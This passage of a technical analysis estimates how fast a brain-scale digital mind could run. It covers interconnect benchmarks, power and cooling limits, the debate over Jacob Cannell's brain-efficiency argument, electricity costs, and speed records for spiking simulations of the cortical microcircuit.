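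The record at the time of the estimate was about 24 trillion TEPS, from the supercomputer Sequoia in November 2014. RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) reports about 204 trillion for the supercomputer Fugaku, which used 152,064 nodes (separate computers in a network) according to the Graph500 list. NVIDIA then topped the November 2025 list with 410 trillion on 8,192 H100 GPUs. If the benchmark were a perfect guide, that cluster could carry one brain's traffic at 0.6 to 23 times real time.

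| Speedup | Messages per second | Multiple of the November 2025 record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.04 to 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ to 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 44 to 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 440 to 16,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 44,000 to 1.6 million |

If performance grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, reaching the last row would take between 360 million and 13 billion H100s. The record has grown only about 17-fold in the eleven years since Sequoia's result.

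This comparison is inexact because NVIDIA's graph had 35 trillion edges, while a brain has five to nine times as many synapses. Each point in a benchmark graph also has about 32 links, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, counting both incoming and outgoing connections. AI Impacts expects the difference in links per point to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges.

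Brains should be easier to handle than random graphs, because many of a neuron's connections are local and a good layout could keep more of the traffic within a chip. A spike with 500 targets on one distant chip can also travel there as a single message and branch on arrival. The number of messages between chips could therefore be far below the number of synaptic events.

But TEPS measures throughput and doesn't show how quickly a cluster can complete a small exchange. At 410 trillion edges a second, a search of NVIDIA's whole graph takes about 0.09 seconds. Graphs of this kind have short paths between most points, so the search probably needs fewer than ten rounds, each lasting around 10 milliseconds or more on average. To reach S = 1,000, a brain simulation with 1-millisecond steps would have to finish each round in a microsecond, and a high benchmark score is no evidence that a cluster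 can do this.

Dedicated hardware avoids the queue inside a chip by giving every connection its own wire. Each wire would be idle most of the time, even at S = 1,000,000. Connections between chips cannot each have their own wire, because even large chips have only tens of thousands of electrical contacts. A chip with as many transistors as a B200 would hold about 770 million synapses, at 270 transistors each.

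Signals from other chips would have to share those contacts. Suppose one in ten spikes comes from another chip and takes 4 bytes to identify its sender. If every synapse needed its own message, each chip would receive 31 to 620 terabytes a second at S = 1,000,000. Nvidia's fast links can bring about 0.9 terabytes a second into a B200, enough for an S of roughly 1,500 to 29,000. Sending one message for all of a spike's targets on the same chip would raise this limit. How much would depend on how well the designers could group connected neurons.

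## Whether the machine could be powered and cooled

Stacking a dedicated machine's silicon into a compact block shortens the signal paths, but all the electricity the block uses turns into heat, and a faster machine produces more heat per second. The power it needs follows from an identity:

power = energy per second of brain time × S

For a machine as efficient as the brain, the energy is about 20 joules, which gives 20 megawatts at S = 1,000,000.

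The total energy a thought uses doesn't depend on the speedup S. At 20 joules per second of brain time, a subjective year takes 175 kilowatt-hours, whether it runs in a calendar year or in 31.5 seconds. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 14 dollars.

### Power at the efficiency of present chips

Present chips are probably less efficient than the brain. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the same rate as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Each operation therefore takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A purpose-built machine with the same energy per operation would need 700 watts to match a brain in real time and 700 megawatts at S = 1,000,000. Estimates of how many operations the brain performs a second vary so widely that these power figures could be far too high or far too low.

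| Operations per second of brain time | Power at S = 1 | S = 1,000 | S = 10,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7 W | 7 kW | 70 kW | 7 MW |
| 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 700 kW | 7 MW | 700 MW |
| 10¹⁷ | 70 kW | 70 MW | 700 MW | 70 GW |
| 10²¹ | 700 MW | 700 GW | 7 TW | 700 TW |
| The brain's own efficiency | 20 W | 20 kW | 200 kW | 20 MW |

The last figure in the 10²¹ row is about 35 times the power humanity now uses in all forms. The table covers only the chips and the memory beside them. Networking, power conversion and cooling can roughly double the total.

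Transistors also leak current while idle, and the power lost this way doesn't depend on S. If each of the 130,000 chips in the smaller dedicated machine leaked 50 watts, the machine would draw 6.5 megawatts from leakage even in real time. At S = 1,000,000, that would add modestly to the power used for switching.

### Why faster switching takes more energy

The energy of an operation also depends on how fast the chip runs. A chip's switching power is roughly

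P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance that the chip charges in each cycle (its capacity to hold electric charge), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If the voltage stayed the same, doubling the frequency would double the power and leave the energy per operation unchanged. But transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. In a common approximation, the highest frequency is proportional to (V − Vₜ)² ÷ V, where Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on.

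With a threshold voltage of 0.5 volts, raising the supply voltage from 0.8 to 1 volt allows a clock 2.2 times as fast. Each operation then takes 1.6 times as much energy, so power rises to 3.5 times its previous level. A designer who wants a higher S should therefore first try to reduce waiting and circuit sharing, since doing so can raise S without a faster clock.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. An H100 operation uses over 200 million times as much energy, although it erases many bits. The brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to set an upper limit on the number of operations the brain's tasks could require.

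### Cannell's case that slowness saves energy

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on graphics and neural networks, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy. He thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical energy limit for irreversible computers. These computers, which include all ordinary chips, turn the energy of their signals into heat. A reversible computer would recover and reuse most of that energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

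Cannell considers Landauer's minimum too low to be useful, because a switch working at that energy would be wrong about half the time. He calculates that a switch at room temperature needs about 0.1 electronvolts to keep errors to one in a hundred, and about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) to be reliable enough for a computer.

His most important step is to apply this to wires, which take up most of the volume of both brains and chips. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long (roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies), and assumes that a bit loses one unit of switching energy at every tile. On these assumptions, a reliable wire uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Weaker signals with complex error correction could lower this to about 10 femtojoules.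 Most wires in real chips fall between these two values.

For the brain, he assumes an average of 10 bits a second along about a billion metres of axons and dendrites. This comes to 10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹, or 1 watt. He estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming each one multiplies signals with a precision of up to 8 bits. The total is within about a factor of ten of the 10 watts he estimates the brain actually uses.

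Cannell also considers whether the brain's low voltages could explain its slowness. Neurons work at about 0.07 volts and a fast chip at 1 volt, but he finds that transistors at neural voltages could still switch millions of times a second. He concludes that energy is the more likely reason. A brain-like machine with the brain's efficiency would use 10 watts at the brain's top speed of about 1 kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. A designer with only 10 watts has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large memory is more useful to an animal that has to learn from decades of experience.

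One of his calculations also shows why a fast machine must store its synaptic weights next to the circuits that use them. In a large GPU, data travels about 3 centimetres between memory and processor. If a simulation read 10¹⁵ bits of weights at every step, each step would take 10¹⁵ bits × 3 × 10⁷ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 3,000 joules. At 100 steps a second, the machine would use 300 kilowatts just to move the weights. The arithmetic is correct, and it implies 3 picojoules per bit, close to the figure of roughly 4 that engineers give for memory mounted beside a GPU.

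The brain leaves its weights in the synapses and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances. Cannell estimates that this takes about 10,000 times less energy than moving the weights, which would reduce the 300 kilowatts to 30 watts. At S = 1,000,000, a machine that moved its weights would need 300 gigawatts for communication, and one that left them in place would need 30 megawatts.

Cannell writes that a superintelligence on conventional hardware would have little speed advantage over an artificial brain with equivalent hardware and the same clock rate. A critic pointed out that this condition excludes any advantage from faster hardware. Cannell replied that digital minds could think much faster than people, but that the fastest would need brain-like designs with few steps in series.

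### Whether wires have a minimum energy

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, an analysis that impressed him but whose physics he couldn't judge. More than a hundred technical comments followed, and most of the objections were about the energy that wires need.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, argues that moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy when it stopped. Erasing a bit does require energy, but even a very reliable memory has to release only Landauer's minimum, because a machine can recover the rest of the energy that held the bit.

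Cannell answered that conventional computers don't recover this energy and that his limit applied only to them. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That settles much of the disagreement about physics, since his critics had objected to the broader wording.

The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed the limit even for ordinary wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he explains that a chip loses energy when it charges and discharges the capacitance between a wire and its surroundings, and that the loss grows with the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a readable signal along a wire. Present chips use the higher voltage for both, so their wires lose (500 ÷ 0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as they would at the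 lower voltage.

His model also explains why real chips come close to Cannell's figure. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* estimated the capacitance of a chip's wires at about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At half a volt, this gives about 16 femtojoules per bit per millimetre if the wire changes voltage for half of the bits. Cannell thought the close match between his model and real wires was very unlikely to be a coincidence. Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence, and the capacitance calculation gives a figure in the right range without using tiles.

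To use the lower voltage, a chip would need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new type of switch. Byrnes describes several candidates, including mechanical switches that open and close a physical contact. Some exist as laboratory demonstrations, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. The 500,000-fold saving is therefore physically possible but has little bearing on what present silicon could do.

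Existing cables provide a more direct test of Cannell's limit. Erdil suggested checking whether an Ethernet cable used less energy than the limit allowed, though he doubted it would. A commenter on Cannell's essay had already noted that 10-gigabit Ethernet can send data through 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end. With traffic counted in both directions, that is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is below even Cannell's lower value of 10.

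One of the prize-winners calculated the loss for a 1-watt signal in 100 metres of thick coaxial cable, where about 0.9 watts turns into heat along the way. The signal that arrives is still so far above the thermal noise that the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than 150 times below Cannell's lower value. A chip couldn't use this cable, which is a couple of centimetres thick and would need ideal coding and very good electronics at both ends to send data that fast. But the cable's low loss would be impossible if every nanometre of wire had to lose a fixed amount of energy.

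Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Erdil, Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and another commenter, spxtr, received 150 dollars each for new and substantial arguments. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had become much more sceptical of Cannell's position and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He is a layman, but the evidence from cables supports his verdict.

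### Yudkowsky's objection about neurons

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and says Yudkowsky misunderstands both Landauer's limit and synapses. Yudkowsky replied that a single spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of charged particles into the cell. The brain then has to pump all of these back, and each pumping step is irreversible. He could not see how such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit.

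Cannell's explanation is that a synapse multiplies a signal by a weight, rather than just passing on a single bit. If it does this with a physical quantity such as charge, its precision depends on how many particles take part. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of their number, so each additional bit of precision needs four times as many. Eight bits need roughly 100,000 particles. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't explain why the brain should need so many.

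The answer depends heavily on how precise the synapses are. Cannell cites measurements suggesting that synapses in the hippocampus average about 5 bits, which needs 1/64 as many particles as 8 bits. He argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, which is true if enough synapses reach 8 bits.

DaemonicSigil proposed avoiding the problem with digital arithmetic. By Cannell's figures, an 8-bit multiplication done with charges takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is below 0.32 electronvolts. That minimum includes only the energy for eventually erasing the 16 bits of input. A conventional multiplier also erases the results of its many intermediate steps, and Cannell objected that it needs wires to connect those steps.

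The brain needs some of its space and energy because of the material it is made of. Davide Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, explains that thinner axons would save both, but that the channels in an axon's membrane open and close at random, so in a much thinner axon one channel opening by chance could set off a false spike. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin says that information, noise and energy are linked "at the thermodynamic level". That link applies to all hardware, but metal wires have no membrane channels, so an axon's minimum thickness doesn't apply to them.

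If Yudkowsky's factor is right, a million-fold machine at the thermodynamic limit would need only about 40 watts. Cannell thinks a conventional machine at that speed with the brain's efficiency would need 10 megawatts, and that better engineering could reduce this by at most about a factor of ten. Even 10 megawatts is within the range that industrial sites use.

### Bigger energy budgets

Several commenters on *Brain Efficiency* asked why energy should matter so much to a machine that doesn't depend on food. One compared the brain to a bird, which travels further per calorie than an aeroplane but takes much longer to get from New York to London. Another thought it wouldn't matter if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as a great mathematician, as long as it was cleverer and thought a thousand times faster.

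Cannell replied that extra hardware allows more minds, not faster ones. He estimated that one GPU of the time had roughly enough arithmetic capacity for a brain but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About a thousand GPUs could together hold one brain-sized network and run a thousand copies of it in real time, using about a kilowatt per copy. A million GPUs would run a million copies, still at normal speed.

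This is a sound objection to just buying more GPUs, because moving the weights and exchanging messages take too long. But it doesn't show that a machine with more power has to be slow. Cannell's own 10-megawatt example is a single brain running at a gigahertz, with memory and processing in the same place.

### What silicon's power density shows

During the 2025 debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate, one of their defenders drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The commenter roughly calculated that silicon gives off about 10,000 times as much power per unit of size as the brain. The commenter concluded that the brain runs far below the speed its methods of thinking would allow on other hardware, so an AI with equally good methods could think much faster.

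The factor of 10,000 is reasonable for a bare chip. A brain gives off 20 watts of heat from about 1.3 litres of tissue, or 15 watts per litre. An H100's silicon gives off 700 watts from well under a cubic centimetre, which is about 70,000 times as much per litre and about 2,600 times as much per unit of surface area.

But power density measures heat, and an electric heater can have a high power density without doing any computation. To compare speeds, the energy needed for the same work has to be included:

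S in a brain-sized machine = ratio of power densities ÷ ratio of energies per second of brain time

If a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 uses 700 joules to do what the brain does with 20 joules, or 35 times as much energy. At that efficiency, a power density 10,000 times the brain's allows a speedup S of about 290. Reaching 10,000 at the same power density would require a machine as efficient as the brain.

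Complete machines are also much less dense than bare chips. A rack of 72 B200-generation chips draws about 120 kilowatts and takes up about 1.4 cubic metres, so its power density is less than six times the brain's. A brain-sized piece of that rack could do the brain's work at about a sixth of real-time speed. Cooling, power supplies and cables take up most of the rack's volume, and a fast machine would have to fit them into much less space.

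### Heat in a compact machine

A spherical machine with the volume of a brain would have a surface of about 0.06 square metres. If it used 20 megawatts, each square metre would have to shed about 330 megawatts of heat. This is about five times what the Sun's surface gives off per square metre, and over 300 times the 1 megawatt per square metre that Cannell gives for GPUs. At the GPU rate, shedding 20 megawatts would take 20 square metres of chip surface.

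Cannell calculated that a gigahertz brain cooled only by radiation would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Critics pointed out that blood cools the brain and air or liquid cools chips. He answered that the temperatures only showed what would happen without such cooling. The more useful question is therefore how much heat a liquid can remove from inside the machine.

Water can carry away more than enough heat. A commenter on Cannell's essay calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres would remove 400 megawatts while warming from 0 to 100 °C. About 96 litres a second would remove 20 megawatts while warming by 50 °C. Drexler's coffee mug relied on a similar flow.

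Getting the heat from the silicon into the water is harder. In 1981, the engineers David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease cut microscopic water channels into a silicon chip and removed 7.9 million watts per square metre, about eight times Cannell's GPU figure. At that rate, 2.5 square metres of chips could shed 20 megawatts. They would fit into a brain's volume if each layer were half a millimetre thick. But Tuckerman and Pease's chip was only a centimetre wide, and forcing water through longer channels takes much higher pressure.

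Allowing more space for cooling makes the machine larger, and its signals then take longer to cross it. Suppose that the chips give off heat at a rate q per square metre and lie in layers a distance p apart. A machine that uses E joules per second of brain time needs E × S ÷ q square metres of chips, so as a cube its width is

width = (E × S × p ÷ q)^(1/3)

A signal with speed v must cross this width within d ÷ S, where d is the delay in the brain. Combining the two conditions gives

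S ≤ (v × d)^(3/4) × (q ÷ (E × p))^(1/4)

The table assumes layers a millimetre apart, Cannell's million watts per square metre, signals travelling at the speed of light in fibre, and a 1-millisecond connection across the full width. It also assumes that switching takes no time.

| Energy per second of brain time | Highest S | Power | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 J (the brain's efficiency) | 800,000 | 16 MW | 25 cm |
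| 700 J (10¹⁵ operations at H100 efficiency) | 330,000 | 230 MW | 61 cm |
| 70,000 J (10¹⁷ operations at H100 efficiency) | 100,000 | 7 GW | 1.9 m |

A machine that wastes a hundred times more energy is only about three times slower, because S depends on the fourth root of E. In the first row, water would need to flow between the layers at only about 1.5 metres a second. Supplying the electricity may be as difficult as removing the heat, since 16 megawatts at 1 volt is a current of 16 million amperes. The machine would need to receive power at a higher voltage and convert it close to the chips, and the converters would take up extra space.

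The table counts only the area needed to remove heat. A machine with a circuit for every synapse would need 210 to 2,100 square metres of silicon regardless of cooling, far more than the 16 square metres in the first row. Spread over that much silicon, 20 megawatts would produce at most a tenth as much heat per square metre as a GPU does. Layers a millimetre apart would then form a cube between 59 centimetres and 1.3 metres wide, roughly twice the width of the tightly packed cubes without cooling. A 1-millisecond connection across the full width would limit S to 340,000 in the smallest cube and 160,000 in the largest, and designers would have to place the ends of faster connections closer together.

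### What the electricity would cost

Twenty megawatts is a small load for a modern data centre, and the largest AI sites now draw close to a gigawatt. A machine as efficient as the brain could therefore run at S = 1,000,000 on a few per cent of such a site's power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about 14 million dollars a year.

At the efficiency of an H100, running a brain of 10¹⁵ operations a second a million times faster would take 700 megawatts, which is most of the output of a large power station. The electricity would cost about 490 million dollars a year. The mind would live through a million subjective years in that time, at about 490 dollars each. The hardware would cost far more. It would take 520,000 B200s to provide enough arithmetic capacity, and at a guess of 35,000 dollars each, they would cost about 18 billion dollars. Even with that capacity, they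 could not run a single mind at that speed.

The power demand becomes prohibitive if the brain's work takes many more operations. If it takes 10¹⁷ operations a second at normal speed, a machine running a million times faster would need 70 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United Kingdom. At S = 10,000, the same machine would need 700 megawatts, which one large site could supply.

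## Digital simulations of neural tissue: how fast they have run

The fastest digital simulation of a realistic piece of cortex reached a speedup S of about 23. Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have run far slower than real time.

### How a simulator advances a network

Most digital simulators move all neurons forward together, one short timestep after another. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide each cycle into four phases:

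1. Update: each processor calculates the new voltages of its neurons and notes which neurons have reached the firing threshold.
2. Collocate: the processors pack the identity numbers of those neurons into messages.
3. Communicate: the processors exchange the messages.
4. Deliver: each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds their weights to the input of the receiving neurons. A spike takes time to travel, so the processor stores each weight in a buffer until the timestep in which the spike should arrive.

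The shortest delay in the network determines how often the processors must exchange spikes. If every spike took at least 1 millisecond to arrive, each processor could work alone for ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In the usual test network, some spikes arrive after only 0.1 milliseconds, so the processors have to communicate at every step. At S = 20, the whole cycle must finish within 5 microseconds.

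Papers in this field usually give a "real-time factor", the clock time divided by the biological time. This is the inverse of S, so a real-time factor of 0.05 means S = 20. "Sub-realtime" therefore means faster than life, as in the title of Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*. "Speedup" can also mislead. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, a review of the field, use it only for the gain from using many processors instead of one.

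### The cortical microcircuit as a common test

Most teams time their simulations on the same network, the cortical microcircuit model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, and represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface. It uses a very simple neuron model, leaky integrate-and-fire, in which the voltage leaks away between inputs and resets after each spike. About half of the neurons' input would come from outside this patch, and simulations replace it with random spikes or a constant current.

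In 10 seconds of biological time, the model produces about 2.47 million spikes, which cause 9.6 billion synaptic events (arrivals of a spike at a synapse). Each 0.1-millisecond timestep therefore has only about 25 spikes on average, but the machine has to deliver them to some 96,000 synapses. Finding 96,000 entries scattered through memory is much harder for a modern chip than doing the arithmetic, which is trivial. Because the model connects its neurons at random, programmers can't shorten the search by storing connected neurons together in memory.

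To check a simulation, researchers compare its firing rates, the irregularity of its spikes and the correlations between neurons with those of a reference run. A match shows that the machine ran the model correctly, but not that the model behaves like real cortex. Senk and colleagues point out in their review that a theory of average activity can predict some of these statistics without simulating individual neurons. The published speeds come from networks whose synapses don't change, and they expect slow processes such as learning to increase simulation time.

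### Speed records from 2018 to 2026

When the model first appeared, one second of biological time took several minutes to simulate. The table shows how speeds have risen since. Every run used the full network and a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds. The energy figures are in nanojoules (billionths of a joule). They are only roughly comparable, since some teams measured the power used by the whole system and others only the power used by the chips.

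| Year | Hardware | S | Energy per synaptic event (nJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | 12 conventional compute nodes | 0.41 | 9,900 |
| 2018 | 1 data-centre GPU (Tesla V100) | 0.54 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 600 |
| 2021 | 1 conventional compute node | 1.5 | 330 |
| 2021 | 2 conventional compute nodes | 1.9 | 480 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 305 FPGAs | 4.1 | 280 |
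| 2023 | 1 consumer GPU (RTX 4090) | 3.7 | 74 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20.4 | 48 |
| 2024 | 1 FPGA | 1.3 | 9 to 21 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 13 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic computer, meaning its design is inspired by the brain. It links large numbers of small, low-power processors, and its designers intended it to simulate neurons in real time with timesteps of 1 millisecond. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports that it had to run more slowly to handle the shorter timesteps of the microcircuit. A year later, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) reported the first real-time run in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, simulating 10 seconds of activity in 10 seconds of clock time. They used the same type of processor, but divided the work on spikes among more of them and started the network in a state that avoided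 an initial burst of firing.

Kurth and colleagues then ran the model faster than real time on ordinary hardware, a single compute node with two 64-core processors. Their table gives speeds of 1.5 times real time for one node and 1.9 for two, while their text gives about 1.4 and 1.7. Going from 32 to 64 cores more than doubled the speed. More cores also bring more cache, so the processors spend less time waiting for main memory. When the work was spread out to give each core its own L3 cache (larger and slower than L1 and L2), the simulation slowed abruptly once a 33rd core was added and had to share one.

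The next two records came from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, used 305 of the 432 FPGAs in IBM's INC-3000 and reached S = 4.06. They recalculated the random connections whenever a neuron fired, instead of storing them. This cut the description of the network from over 2.5 gigabytes to about 350 megabytes, but it wouldn't work for a brain whose individual synapses change with experience. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, stored every synapse and still reached S = 20.4 with 35 FPGA boards.

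The current record is S = 22.7, which Schöfmann and colleagues reached with four of Graphcore's intelligence processing units (IPUs), chips designed for machine learning. Each of the 5,888 cores has 624 kilobytes of its own fast memory, so the simulation never has to read from separate memory chips. It ran only 11 per cent faster than neuroAIx had three years earlier. It used 3.6 times less energy per synaptic event than neuroAIx, but the neuroAIx figure includes memory and other parts of the boards, while the IPU figure covers only the processors.

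Some reports of fast neuromorphic chips compare their speed with that of other simulation software, which doesn't determine S. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2 (2025)* reports that Intel's Loihi 2 chips ran a model of the fruit fly's brain about 3 to 350 times faster than Brian 2, a simulation program for conventional computers. S could be above or below 1 at any of these speedups.

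Even the most efficient runs use far more energy than living tissue. A synaptic event in the brain takes between 19 and 760 femtojoules, according to estimates that Senk and colleagues cite, while the IPUs use 13 nanojoules, at least 17,000 times as much. At that rate, the 18 to 640 trillion events in a second of human brain activity would take between 230,000 and 8.3 million joules, at least 300 times the 700 joules that follow from Carlsmith's central estimate and the arithmetic efficiency of an H100. The 13 nanojoules include the energy the chips use while moving data and waiting, which an estimate from arithmetic alone leaves out.

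### Where the time goes in a small network

On the INC-3000, an average timestep took 24.6 microseconds. Before each step, every FPGA had to signal a central one and wait for a signal to continue. Heittmann and colleagues measured this exchange with no neurons to simulate, and it took up to 18 microseconds. That delay alone would have kept S below 5.6. They also calculated that more complicated neurons, which need more arithmetic, would change the speed by only about 7 per cent.

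Kauth and colleagues measured the sources of delay separately by building artificial networks that used only some parts of their machine. Ten neurons that never fired took 755 nanoseconds per timestep on a single board, which already limits S to about 130. Filling the board with 2,550 such neurons raised the time to 2,090 nanoseconds. Synchronizing 25 boards added about 2,100 nanoseconds, about as much as the full board's entire timestep.

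They then varied the size of the microcircuit. With only 77 neurons, a single board reached S = 124, the highest speed in their tests. The full 35-board cluster reached only 34 with the same 77 neurons, because the boards had to wait for each other. Increasing the network a thousandfold to its full size lowered the cluster's speed to 20.4. So about 60 per cent of each timestep in the full simulation was time the cluster would need even for an almost empty network.

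Using more hardware can make a small network run slower. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four IPUs to eight, S fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6. On four IPUs, each core has only about 13 neurons, so updating them is the shortest phase and delivering spikes is the longest. An average thread (one of six streams of instructions in each core) handles 2.7 synaptic events per step, but the busiest thread may have several times as many, and all the others must wait for it.

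GPUs have a similar problem. A GPU program starts several separate routines in each timestep, and Senk and colleagues cite a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds for starting each one. GeNN, the program behind the fastest GPU result in the table, starts four. The delays total at least 10 microseconds per step, which would limit S to about 10 even if the computation itself took no time.

### Speed against network size

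The human brain has about a million times as many neurons as the microcircuit. Simulations on that scale have run on supercomputers or large groups of GPUs, and most have been much slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) collects the results of earlier large simulations and adds its own.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Timestep | Hardware | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
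| 0.1% of the microcircuit | 77 | 300,000 | 0.1 ms | 1 FPGA board | 124 |
| Full microcircuit | 77,169 | 300 million | 0.1 ms | 4 IPUs | 22.7 |
| Mouse-scale cortex | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 ms | Blue Gene/L | 0.1 |
| Cat-scale cerebellum | 1 billion | – | 1 ms | Shoubu | 1.3 |
| Cat-scale cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 0.1 ms | IBM supercomputer, 147,456 processors | 0.0016 at 1 Hz |
| Large cortical network | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 0.1 ms | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 0.003 |
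| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | – | GPU cluster | 0.008 to 0.015 |

At an average firing rate of 1 hertz, IBM's cat-scale simulation of 2009 would take about 643 seconds of clock time to simulate one second of biological time, so S, the ratio of biological time to clock time, would be about 0.0016. Higher firing rates take longer because there are more spikes to process. Lu and colleagues list the run with a rate of 19.1 hertz, and if the time rises in proportion to the rate, S was about 0.00008.

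The Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a human brain, and its wiring follows brain scans. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The simulation time less than doubled although the firing rate more than quadrupled, so a large part of the computation probably doesn't depend on the number of spikes. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, far fewer than the 180 to 320 trillion that AI Impacts estimates for a human brain.

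Simulation speed seems to depend more on the number of synapses than on the number of neurons. The Digital Twin Brain ran faster than the K computer's cortical network despite having 14 times as many neurons, perhaps partly because it averages fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,000 in the K computer's network. The cat-scale model of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, ran slightly faster than real time with a billion neurons. Cells in the cerebellum have relatively few connections, and their regular arrangement makes it easier to divide the work.

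The table compares machines of different ages, so it exaggerates the effect of size. A larger network doesn't have to run more slowly if the machine grows with it. When Kauth and colleagues went from 8 boards to 30, with 1,929 neurons on each, S stayed near 20, declining slightly. But their machine sends every spike to every board, so if the network were a million times larger, each board would have to process a million times as many spikes. They expect that larger clusters will need a different method, which sends spikes only to the boards that need them. Rhodes and colleagues, by contrast, thought SpiNNaker could keep running in real time as networks grew.

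### Memory and links between chips

In large simulations, the main problem is moving data. According to Lu and colleagues, the limits are memory size and how fast data can move between memory, processors and nodes, rather than calculation. Uneven wiring makes this worse. In their model, the best-connected regions have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as the least connected, so some processors must send much more data than others. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the links between chips are bigger obstacles than processing power.

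The IPU record shows how hard it is to solve both problems at once. The microcircuit needs at least four IPUs to fit in their built-in memory. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need between 1.3 million and 13 million IPUs. All of them would have to exchange spikes, and going from four IPUs to eight already slowed the microcircuit down. Using separate memory chips would reduce the number of processors but make reads slower.

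### How much faster digital machines could go

Researchers set these records mostly with hardware built for other purposes. IPUs and GPUs are made for machine learning and graphics. The FPGAs in INC-3000 and neuroAIx ran at only 150 and 189 megahertz, less than a tenth of the 2 gigahertz in Bostrom's comparison. SpiNNaker's designers built it to simulate neurons, but they aimed for real time and used an old manufacturing process. A machine designed only to run one network quickly could probably be much faster.

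At S = 22.7, a timestep takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 cycles of the IPU's 1.85-gigahertz clock. The calculations for a simple neuron take only about 100 of these cycles. If a timestep took no longer than that, S would be nearly 2,000. The cores spend most of the remaining cycles passing on spikes, looking up synapses and waiting for each other.

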